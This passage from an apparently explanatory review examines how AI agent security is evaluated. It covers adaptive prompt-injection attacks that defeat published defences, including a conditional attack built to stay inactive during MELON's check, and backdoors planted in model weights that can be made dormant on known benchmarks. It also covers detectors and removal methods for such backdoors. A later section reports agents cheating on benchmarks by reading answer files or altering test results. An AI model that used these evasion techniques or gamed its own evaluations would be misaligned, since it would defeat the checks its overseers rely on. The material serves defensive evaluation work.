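In stage 3, the adaptive attacker succeeded on 20% of the cases it tried against the Sanitizer and 12.5% of those it tried against PromptArmor. The stage 3 figures make this difference look fivefold because the attacker had far more cases to work on against the Sanitizer, where 87.5% were still unbroken, compared with 28% for PromptArmor. PromptArmor's remaining cases were also probably the hardest ones.

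PromptArmor's published attack success rate on AgentDojo was 0.47%, so anyone relying on that figure would have been badly misled. The Sanitizer's 30% also deserves some caution, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues designed both the attack and the winning defence, and they gave the adaptive attacker only ten rounds. An outside team with more time might well attack it more successfully. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also claim that their procedure "bypasses all existing defenses", but they report results for only these two.

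### Twelve defences that had looked secure

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a larger team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, put much more effort into attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules.

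Their automated attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker generates candidate texts, scores how close each comes to succeeding, and uses the best ones to produce the next batch. The team ran versions based on reinforcement learning, gradients (which require access to the model's weights) and genetic search, in which a language model varies the most successful texts. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

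Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, prompt sandwiching and Spotlighting, which uses delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text, had kept attack success as low as 1%. The genetic search raised it above 95% for both. Attack success against Meta SecAlign, the specially trained model that did fairly well on AgentDyn, rose from 2% to 96%. The PIGuard classifier was the most resistant of the four detectors, but attacks still succeeded against it 71% of the time.

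Attacks on a defence called MELON succeeded more often when the attacker model had information about how it worked. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an instruction hidden in the data. The genetic search beat MELON 76% of the time without this information. When the attacker model could read how MELON worked, it told the agent to ignore the hidden instruction whenever the task was to summarise, and success rose to 95%. This made the attack conditional, like a backdoor, so it stayed inactive during MELON's second run.

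On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human competitors 100%. A tester who relies on one automated attack can therefore miss weaknesses that people find. The human figure pools everyone's successes, so it doesn't show that a typical person is better than the search.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power it would take. They acknowledge that a company facing mostly opportunistic attackers may still benefit from a cheap detector. They also tested each defence on the benchmarks from its original paper, so their figures can't be used to rank the defences.

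The results of "adaptive" attacks can vary widely with the attacker's resources. Nasr and colleagues used a genetic search against Meta SecAlign that succeeded in 96% of cases. When He and colleagues ran the same kind of search against a version built on Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded in only 12.5%. But their attacker was a 4-billion-parameter model, and it hijacked even the undefended Llama model in only 17.5% of cases. Most of the apparent security therefore came from a weak attacker, a target model too limited to carry out the attacks, or both.

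Even a modest adaptive attacker can reveal differences between defences that look identical on fixed attacks. Using the open model Qwen3.6-27B, He and colleagues compared their own training method, PIPETTE, with an earlier one, SecOPD.

| Attack on AgentDojo | SecOPD | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|
| Five fixed attacks, on average | 0.52% | 0.48% |
| Genetic search, up to 248 attempts per case | 30% (12 of 40) | 5% (2 of 40) |

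The search used no specific information about PIPETTE, so an attacker who knows about the defence might narrow the gap. The rows also use different sets of tasks, so the useful comparison is between the two columns within each row.

### Developing attacks on one set of tasks and testing on another

An attacker who tries hundreds of variations on the same few tasks will find some that work on those tasks by luck, so the tester needs to know whether the best ones also work on other tasks. The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used a simple method for this in tests from January 2025, which it describes in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

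The institute tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. Its staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks using a random selection of user tasks from AgentDojo's office environment, then measured how often the attacks succeeded on held-out tasks from the same environment. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the victim's applications.

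Setting tasks aside for testing only works if they differ enough from the training tasks. He and colleagues trained their defences on AgentDyn and tested them on AgentDojo, with no task in common. But AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, and the two share tools for email, calendars, banking and files. The defences might do worse in a company with very different tools.

### What an adaptive attacker can do with a backdoor

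All these results are about prompt injection or jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues mention that published defences against backdoors have failed in the same way, but they did not test any. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and concludes that no benchmark among them evaluates attacks that build up over several sessions or wait for a trigger. This is too strong, since the survey itself describes BackdoorLLM as a backdoor benchmark, but most of the evidence on adaptive attacks does come from work on prompt injection and jailbreaks. In January 2026, CAISI (2026) was still asking the public how to measure the security of agents, in a request for information that named backdoors among the risks.

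The lesson applies somewhat differently to backdoors. An attacker who hides instructions in an invoice can watch the agent ignore them and send a better invoice the next day, but an attacker who plants a backdoor in a model's weights can't revise it once the company has downloaded the checkpoint. Before then, the attacker can take as long as they like, using their own copy of the model to adjust the backdoor until it passes the public benchmarks and any published detector.

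Afterwards, the attacker may still decide when to supply the trigger, what text to put around it and how often to try. The attacker may also be able to replace a backdoor in memory or in a tool by sending another email or publishing another update.

A fair test of a backdoor in the weights would therefore have two phases. In the first, a team that knows the defence and most of the test plants the backdoor, revises it as often as its budget allows, and then hands over the final checkpoint. In the second, another team runs that checkpoint on tasks the first team has never seen and tries several ways of delivering the trigger. If the first team learned about the defence only after handing over the checkpoint, the result would apply only to careless attackers.

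### Thousands of attacks that use the same trick

Developers often search automatically for attacks that work and then train the agent to resist them. He and colleagues found a case where more attacks did not give a better defence.

He and colleagues compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, each of which trains a language model to write prompt injections. Both tools attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 pairs of user tasks and attacker tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the pairs and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection of attacks, and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. Under whichever of these attacks worked best, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 of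 40 test cases (47.5%), while the copy trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 11 (27.5%).

They attribute this to the tools reusing a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both tools have features that encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it satisfied these features by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

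To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe the trick behind each successful attack, then condensed the descriptions into a short list of basic strategies for each attack method. Another model rated, from 0 to 1, how well each list accounted for attacks from a different source. RL-Hammer's list levelled off at about 0.2 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving after the early rounds. The list for PIPETTE's attack tool reached about 0.6. That tool earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy not yet on its list.

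The table gives the number of the 40 test cases on which each trained model failed.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised training | 6 | 8 | 2 |

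He and colleagues stress that PISmith gave the weaker defence in three of the four rows. But two of those three differences are only one or two cases. If the two groups of 40 cases had been independent samples, chance would produce a gap as large as 19 to 11 roughly one time in ten. The 40 cases were also not typical. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, the team chose them because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

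The results also don't show that a large collection does harm. PIPETTE's collection for Qwen3-4B gave the best defence, but it was both the largest, at 8,299 attacks, and the most varied, so the experiment can't separate the effects of size and variety. He et al. add that they haven't checked their strategy ratings against human judgement, and they don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause.

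An earlier experiment cited in *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated prompt injection, provides some independent support for their explanation. The experiment added computer-generated attacks to a model's training data. These attacks clustered around two templates, and after the training, the success rate of an unfamiliar type of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Even if this explanation is incomplete, the number of attacks in a benchmark is a poor guide to how many weaknesses it can find. Suppose a benchmark runs ten techniques 20 times each, and the agent resists nine of them completely but gives in to the tenth 18 times. The overall attack success rate is 9%, but an attacker who knows about the tenth technique will succeed 90% of the time. *AutoPI* recommends reporting the number of techniques a benchmark covers alongside the attack success rate. Reporting the rate for each technique and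 highlighting the highest would also help.

For backdoors, a tester could count each combination of location, kind of trigger and target action as one attack. Three hundred supplier names that all cause the same email from the same checkpoint would then be one attack, though they help estimate one rate precisely. Counts of techniques are hard to compare between benchmarks because each team draws up its own list.

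### How precise a rate is

Suppose the target action occurs in 12 of 100 runs. The attack success rate is 12%, but another 100 runs would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. With $\hat p$ for the measured rate, $n$ for the number of runs and $z = 1.96$, it is

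$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 12 successes in 100 independent runs, the 95% Wilson interval is about 7% to 20%. A tester who then changes the agent and measures 17% has no good evidence that it has become less secure. When no attack succeeds in 100 runs, the interval's upper limit is 3.7%, close to the 3% that the rule of three gives.

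The formula assumes independent runs, but the invoice suite repeats each of its 20 tasks five times. Twelve successful attacks could be spread over 12 tasks, or they could come from two tasks where the attack succeeds every time and a third where it succeeds twice.

Resampling by task accounts for this. A short program draws 20 tasks at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and keeps all five runs of each task it draws. It calculates the attack success rate, repeats the process several thousand times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the rates.

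| How the 12 successes are distributed | 95% range when resampling by task |
|---|---|
| One success in each of 12 tasks | 8% to 16% |
| Five successes in each of two tasks, two in a third | 0% to 27% |

The lower end of the second range can't be the true rate, because the tester has seen the attack work and the rate must be above zero. This is a limit of using the method with so few tasks. The upper end is the important part. The tester can narrow the range by writing 20 more tasks, but running the same 20 another five times will hardly help.

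An average can also hide rare but serious failures. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) recommends running an agent several times on each task and reporting the variation, the worst result and how often a critical failure occurs. For an agent that makes payments, the worst of five runs may matter more than the average.

### Attackers who can try again

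Someone who can attack repeatedly needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has an independent success rate $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A rate of 5% per attempt therefore becomes

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

over 20 attempts. A supplier who can send 20 invoices has about a 64% chance of hijacking an agent that resists 95% of the time.

This calculation is only correct if every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose the 5% average comes from an attack that always works on one task in 20 and never works on the others. Someone who picks a task at random and attacks it 20 times still has only a 5% chance of succeeding, because repeating the attack on the same task gives the same result.

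CAISI's tests fall between these extremes. Their five attacker goals ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every goal had had a 57% rate, at least one of 25 independent attempts would almost always have succeeded, so at least one goal must have remained difficult. Testers should therefore measure the success rate over repeated attempts for each goal, instead of calculating it from the single-attempt average.

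A low score also means more when the attacker gets repeated attempts. PIPETTE scored 5% under the genetic search, meaning that 5% of cases were broken at least once in up to 248 attempts. That is a much better result than 5% on a single attempt, so evaluations should always report the number of attempts next to the rate.

The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attacker. Sending another email takes almost no effort, but a failed attempt to redirect a large payment might lead the company to investigate. If the backdoor is in the model's weights, ordinary users may supply the trigger many times a day without the attacker doing anything, so even an unreliable backdoor could succeed within a week.

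### When the agent attacks the test

So far the attacker has been someone outside the agent. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that the agent itself can also attack the benchmark. They are mainly concerned about agents that look for security flaws in software, because an agent good at this may also find flaws in the test.

Their invented example, BrokenBench, gives an agent several programs to examine inside a container, a restricted environment on a larger machine. The correct answers are stored outside the container. The agent discovers that it can reach the software that manages the containers, uses this to read the answers, and gets a perfect score without examining any of the programs.

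Abdelnabi and colleagues describe a real case in which agents on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, began to recognise the test after processing about 30 million tokens and searched the web for its specification. They also cite an audit in which agents altered test results through configuration files and could exploit every task on well-known benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. Because the audit encouraged its agents to cheat, it shows that these benchmarks are easy to cheat on but is weaker evidence of how often agents cheat unprompted. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a security test seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

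An agent that pays invoices has less reason to look for the scorer than a coding agent with a command line, and usually fewer tools for doing so. If the harness keeps its configuration in a folder that the coding agent can open, the agent may read the name of the trigger. If the log of target actions is in the same folder, the agent could change it, perhaps accidentally while tidying up files. In both cases the score would no longer measure the backdoor.

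Abdelnabi and colleagues propose several remedies, and most of them suit a small suite:

- **Isolation.** The answers, the scorer and the logs belong on a separate machine or account that the agent can't reach. Instructions not to cheat are no substitute, because the test would then depend on the good behaviour that it is supposed to measure.
- **Canary values.** A canary is a random string placed where an honest agent has no reason to look. The tester could put a new one in the configuration file for each run. If it turns up in the trajectory, the agent has read the file and the run doesn't count.
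- **Outside monitoring.** Software outside the agent's environment records which files it opens, what code it writes and what it connects to. The agent can't edit this record.
- **A trial attack on the benchmark.** The tester tells an agent to get a high score by any means and gives it a fixed budget. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest $10,000 as an example, and admit that surviving such an attack is no guarantee.

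A canary reveals that an agent has read a file only if the agent repeats it. An agent that reads the configuration file but uses only the trigger's name would not include the canary in its output, so the record of opened files is better evidence. The result of a trial attack also goes out of date, because next year's model may exploit the same test for a tenth of the price.

### Fresh tasks or repeatable results

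Benchmarks go out of date even if nobody cheats. Abdelnabi and colleagues recall that researchers kept using intrusion detection data from the 1990s for more than a decade, although it was obsolete within two years. Published tasks and solutions also end up in language models' training data, so a newer model may score better because it has seen the answers.

Another reason to avoid familiar tasks in backdoor tests is that an attacker can read a public benchmark in advance and train the backdoor to stay dormant on it. *Kerkoporta* has already restricted a backdoor to harnesses that contain a particular tool. An attacker could instead make a backdoor inactive whenever the model sees the tool names of a well-known benchmark.

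Keeping the tasks private helps with both problems, but then outsiders can't check them. The audits of AgentDojo and ASB were able to find serious faults because the code was public. If those benchmarks had been private, researchers might still be quoting attack success rates inflated by forced tools. A private test can also become outdated without anyone outside noticing, and if a company publishes only its own score on a private test, readers have to trust the company a great deal.

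New tasks make it difficult to compare results over time. If an agent's attack success rate falls from 20% to 10% after a change of tasks, the agent may have improved or the new tasks may be easier. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping some tasks fixed, so that people can compare results across years, and changing the others regularly. They liken this to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people's shopping does. Agents could write the new tasks, but an agent that resembles the one under test may have the same blind spots.

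For the invoice agent, a tester could keep ten tasks and replace the other ten every three months, along with the triggers. Running an old, unchanged agent on both sets shows whether the new tasks are equally hard. Suppose these are the attack success rates:

| Agent | Permanent tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's agent, unchanged | 20% | 22% |
| This year's agent | 5% | 21% |

The two sets are about equally hard for the old agent, so the new agent's improvement is probably limited to tasks that it, or the people who trained it, had already seen. With only ten tasks in each set, the tester would need to see this pattern more than once before relying on it. The comparison also requires the old agent to stay the same. A provider may withdraw or change a closed model, so a saved checkpoint of an open model, run in a fixed version of the harness, is a safer reference.

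Testers can publish each set of tasks after retiring it, along with the triggers, trajectories and scoring code, so that others can check the earlier results without spoiling the current test. Recording a cryptographic hash of the tasks before testing would also prove that nobody changed them after seeing the scores.

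## Testing backdoor detectors and removal methods

A team that downloads a checkpoint usually doesn't know whether it has a backdoor, let alone which trigger would activate it. Planting a known trigger in a copy measures only susceptibility, so the team could instead run a detector, which looks for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger. It could also apply a removal method, which tries to destroy any backdoor present. Both need testing before the team relies on them.

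### How to test a detector fairly

A backdoor detector's detection rate is the share of backdoored checkpoints it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean checkpoints it flags. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a detector that flags every checkpoint has a detection rate of 100%, and one that flags none has a false-alarm rate of 0%.

The backdoored and clean checkpoints should be made the same way. Suppose a tester fine-tunes 50 backdoored copies of an open model and compares them with 50 untouched models from a public hub. A detector that merely recognised fine-tuning would get a perfect score, but it would also flag every clean fine-tuned model. The tester can instead make the checkpoints in pairs, with the same base model, tasks and training settings, and leave the triggered examples out of one copy's training data. Some clean copies should also have harmless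 fixed behaviours, such as answering every refund request with the same paragraph, because a detector might mistake these for backdoors.

The detector's makers should not know the triggers or the types of attack in advance. If they developed the detector on rare trigger words, the test should go beyond new words to include everyday phrases, dates, tool outputs and direct edits to the weights. They should set the alarm threshold before they see any results.

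Even a large test gives imprecise rates. If a detector catches 90 of 100 backdoored checkpoints, the 95% interval for its detection rate is about 83% to 94%. If it flags none of 100 clean ones, its false-alarm rate could still be 3%.

### How Microsoft's scanner looks for a trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples from their training, and that a trigger measurably changes a model's internal behaviour. The scanner uses both findings in four steps.

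The scanner first gets the model to output memorised text. A chat model receives each user message after a standard opening marker. The scanner supplies the text up to that marker, leaves out the message, and lets the model continue, which often produces text from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of settings that control how the model selects words.

In the second step, the scanner groups similar texts from the output and takes the largest group. It then finds the fragments that recur in that group, with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA.

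Next, it cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens and puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts. Each candidate $x$ gets a score, averaged over the prompts:

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

A low score suggests that the candidate may be a trigger. The first term measures attention, which is how strongly one part of the text influences the model's processing of another. In backdoored models, attention from the prompt's words to the trigger was low, as if the model handled the trigger separately. The second term measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, which falls sharply when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The third measures how likely the model's normal answer still is when the candidate is present. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set each term's importance.

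Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To check for a fixed reply, it gives the model 24 simple questions and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. To check for insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, one token of a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the trigger, or the trigger word in a different position, could activate a backdoor. But this may not hold against a careful attacker because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, further training could teach a model to ignore everything except the exact trigger.

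### What the scanner's results cover

| Planted behaviour | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a fixed hostile phrase | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Writes insecure code | 5 of 6 | Not reported |

The team used several methods to fine-tune models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In the five fixed-phrase cases it missed, the scanner either left the trigger out of its candidates or ranked other text higher, such as pieces of the hostile phrase.

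These are good results for a method that doesn't start with a list of possible triggers, but the test wasn't blind. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves. All 41 models in the first row had the same trigger and hostile phrase, so the experiment covered only two distinct backdoors. The team also used different score weights and a different final check for each behaviour. Someone scanning an unknown checkpoint wouldn't know which version to use, which weakens the claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour.

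The false-alarm figures are weaker still, because with no alarms on only 13 clean models, the true rate could be as high as 21%. The published results for clean models also use only the check for fixed replies. In one of the five successes with insecure code, the scanner recovered a code fragment that looked nothing like the real trigger but still made the model write more flawed programs. The fragment might have had the same effect on a clean model, but we can't tell without scoring clean models in the same way.

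Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their scanner beat two earlier detectors, ICLScan and BAIT. ICLScan found few backdoors even when the researchers supplied the hostile phrase. The comparison with BAIT is less clear because they give its detection rate on a group of 12 models as 0.923, which is 12 out of 13 and impossible for 12 models.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a model they can access only through an API. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It may also miss triggers that developers plant as "fingerprints" to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

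### Would it work on an agent?

Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner on agents or tool calls. The scanner might find some agent backdoors, since a tool call that always sends data to the same address is much like a fixed reply. It would need a new final check that counts unauthorised tool calls, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that others could add such checks.

The scanner would probably miss other agent backdoors. In *Kerkoporta*, one backdoor needed both the trigger and a particular tool in the harness's list. The scanner puts its candidate triggers in front of short questions, such as one about the capital of France, without offering the model any tools, so it could try the right trigger without activating the backdoor. In a Lazarus-style edit, the attacker rewrites a few neurons instead of training the model on many poisoned examples, so there may be little memorised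 text for the scanner to extract.

Triggers based on meaning are also hard to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised poison in a backdoored model they had trained and found only weak evidence of it. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe attempts to recover triggers such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers already knew what the backdoor made the model do.

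Haselhorst and colleagues propose a detector that doesn't depend on memorised text. They train a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 harmless prompts, then compare the two models on a larger set. The imitator wasn't trained on examples of the backdoor activating, so the models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

Their test was fairer than most in one respect, because four of the eight backdoors came from other researchers and every suspect model was tested on the same 518 groups of prompts. The detector scored between 0.30 and 0.80 on a 0-to-1 measure of how well the relevant groups filled the top ten places in its ranking, while a random order would score about 0.02 or less. But the team added some groups by hand because they were close to the triggers, so the prompts were not chosen entirely independently of the backdoors.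 The method also only produces a ranking, so anyone using it would still have to decide how large a difference justifies rejecting a checkpoint.

Another approach is to look for the trigger in the model's weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tested such a method on two small models, GPT-2-medium and SmolLM2-360M. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the method's top candidate was a token from the real trigger. This is promising, although 14 out of 14 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 81%. When Khilar trained eight models to evade the method, the trigger still ranked first in some parts of the weights but no longer ranked first overall. Khilar identified the cause of this failure but did not fix it.

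### Detectors tried on multi-step agents

In ordinary chatbots, a backdoored model gives unusually high probabilities to the words the attacker wants, and CleanGen, an earlier defence, relies on this sign. To test whether it also works on agents, Feng and colleagues measured these probabilities in BackdoorAgent's applications. The attacker's words got only slightly higher probabilities on average, and the difference varied between tasks, even when the attacks succeeded.

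They attribute this to the length of an agent's run. The harmful action may come many steps after the trigger, mixed in with ordinary reasoning, retrieved memories and tool outputs. Tool calls could also make the signal harder to detect, because much of an ordinary call is predictable. When the invoice agent copies an account number from a file, it should give each digit a probability close to 1, whether the number belongs to the plumber or the attacker.

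The trial does not show that CleanGen fails on backdoors in an agent's weights. Feng and colleagues call it preliminary, and most of BackdoorAgent's attacks change the text the model reads. A clean model that follows a poisoned memory entry has no backdoor in its weights for CleanGen to detect. A more informative trial would test backdoored and clean checkpoints in the same harness and report both false positive and false negative rates.

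*Malice in Agentland* tested more defences, and Boisvert and colleagues matched them to the point at which the attacker entered.

| Point of attack | Defences tested |
|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Screening the data before training (τ-Bench only), guardrails while the agent runs |
| Backdoored base model | Watch the Weights, a detector that examines the weights, and GPT-5 as a judge |
| Poisoned environment | Screening the data before training, guardrails while the agent runs |

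The four guardrail models and the weight-based detector all failed to detect or prevent the malicious behaviour under realistic conditions. One reason is that the target action was an ordinary kind of tool call. Sending a customer's details to a web address may be part of the agent's job, and a guardrail can't detect the theft without information about which addresses the company uses.

The failure of Watch the Weights doesn't show that every method that analyzes weights would fail. An imperfect data screen could help more than its detection rate suggests. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned samples had no effect, so a screen that removed 60 of 100 might have prevented the backdoor. However, the attacker could supply 250 samples, and 100 would remain if the screen removed the same proportion.

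### Comparing a checkpoint with its original

After Lazarus, Microsoft advised comparing each checkpoint with its claimed base model. This is easy if the publisher claims to have changed nothing, because comparing the two files' cryptographic hashes will reveal any edit, even to a single neuron.

Most downloaded checkpoints are not exact copies. Fine-tuning can change almost every weight, and quantization rounds them all. The comparison then shows millions of differences, and the company has to decide whether they include a malicious edit to fewer than ten neurons. Microsoft gave no detection rate or false-alarm rate for this case with its advice, so we can't say how often the comparison would succeed. A tester could measure both rates by applying a Lazarus-style edit to half of a large set of honestly fine-tuned checkpoints and leaving the other half unchanged.

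If the publisher only quantized a known model, a company can sometimes avoid the problem by downloading the original and quantizing it with the same software and settings. If the two files match, the publisher added nothing. Neither kind of comparison can reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A team that can't find a backdoor might still try to remove it. The earlier experiments on poisoned base models showed that ordinary fine-tuning is unreliable for this. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a more unusual method. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to stop responding to that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too.

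They used Qwen3-8B, an open model, on AgentDyn's tasks for office work, banking and everyday life. The hidden triggers included the user's location, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style. The target actions included deleting files, transferring money and changing a password. In each experiment, the defensive backdoor had a different trigger and action from the hidden backdoor, since a real defender wouldn't know the hidden trigger or action.

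The paper reports that planting the defensive backdoor erased about 56% of the hidden backdoors. That figure is based on 100 of the 115 experiments and excludes the 15 in which the defensive backdoor failed to install.

| State of the hidden backdoor after the defensive one was in place | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| "Rerouted": the agent still recognised the trigger but had stopped performing the hidden action | 19 |
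| Partly preserved | 10 |
| Still working | 15 |

In 75 of Huang and colleagues' 100 experiments, the attacker's original action almost vanished. Their conclusion that a hidden backdoor survived almost as often as it disappeared is therefore too pessimistic if the concern is the original action. They also call it a takeover when the hidden trigger is rerouted to the defender's action, but the trigger set off that action at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 rerouted cases. A defender can limit the damage by choosing a harmless action, such as writing a line to a log.

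The next stage was to unlearn the defensive backdoor. In one version, the agent learned to ignore the known trigger and do the user's task, after which the hidden backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In the other, the agent learned to announce the trigger, refuse the harmful action and carry on, and the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. Training the agent to ignore the trigger therefore seems to work better, though the groups are small. The 40 runs also disproportionately included cases where the hidden backdoor had already faded, so they are weaker evidence about persistent backdoors than the totals suggest.

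Huang and colleagues don't report a control in which a backdoored model received the same amount of extra training on clean data alone, so their study can't show that the defensive backdoor was necessary. The backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* survived clean fine-tuning, which suggests that the defensive backdoor contributed something, but those experiments used different models and tasks.

#### When removal failed

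Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When a model had two to four of them, adding a defensive backdoor erased only 28 of 78, or 36%. But in a test that assumed the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers, unlearning that backdoor directly also removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors in the same models. The exceptions were concentrated in particular cases. For example, after the researchers unlearned a backdoor triggered by network addresses, another that transferred money in response to French requests still worked every time.

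The attacker's choice of training examples also affected whether a backdoor survived the defensive training. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived and planted them again, using example trajectories from a different teacher model. Both versions of each backdoor worked 100% of the time before the defensive training, but the training erased four of the five planted with the new examples. An attacker could therefore try several teachers and publish the checkpoint with the most durable backdoor. None of the hidden backdoors in the study was designed to survive this defence.

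Removing the harmful action didn't always remove the model's ability to recognise the trigger. Models that learned to refuse the defensive backdoor's action still announced its trigger every time. Signs of the hidden trigger also remained in the internal layers of a model that had returned to normal behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly found that, in models that switched language when they saw a trigger, the internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response. It is unclear whether an attacker could use these traces to restore a backdoor easily.

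Huang and colleagues trained their agents to announce each trigger with a set phrase, which made the experiments easier to score but less realistic. Triggers of the same type shared a phrase. They found that a hidden backdoor never remained fully intact when the defensive trigger was of the same type, and they think the shared phrase explains this. A real attacker would have no reason to include such a phrase, so a defender shouldn't count on the same result.

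The study used only one model and one test environment. A more basic problem is that a real defender would have difficulty checking the result without knowing the hidden trigger. Huang and colleagues knew the trigger, so they could measure what was left of the original backdoor, but a defender can confirm only that the defensive backdoor is gone.

### Why most alerts can be false

If backdoored checkpoints are rare, even a small false-alarm rate produces many more false alerts than real ones. Suppose a public hub has 10,000 checkpoints, 10 of them backdoored. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 9 backdoored checkpoints and about 100 clean ones.

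| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | About 100 | About 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | About 109 | About 9,891 | 10,000 |

About 9 of the 109 alerts (8%) are real. A company that publicly accused every flagged publisher would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. The alerts are still useful because they narrow the search from 10,000 checkpoints to 109, and a flagged checkpoint has an 8% chance of having a backdoor, up from 0.1% before the test.

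A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it will confirm about eight of the nine real alerts and about one of the 100 false ones. Running the same detector twice would mostly repeat its mistakes. Microsoft's scanner has an advantage because it returns a suspected trigger, which the team can test in an isolated copy of the agent to see whether it causes an unauthorised action.

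It would also be hard to establish the 1% false-alarm rate in this example. By the rule of three, that would take about 300 clean checkpoints without a single false alarm. Microsoft's test used 13 clean models, so the true rate could be as high as 21%, which would mean about 2,000 false alerts on the same hub.

### What a clean scan entitles a team to conclude

In the example, one of the 9,891 checkpoints that pass the scan has a backdoor. A clean result therefore reduces the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900. Nobody knows the real share of backdoored checkpoints, but a team can still work out how much a clean scan should change its estimate. If $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, a clean result changes the odds of a backdoor as follows:

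$$\text{odds after the scan} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$, a clean scan reduces the odds of a backdoor to about a tenth of their earlier value. A scanned checkpoint from an anonymous publisher may still be riskier than an unscanned one from a trusted developer.

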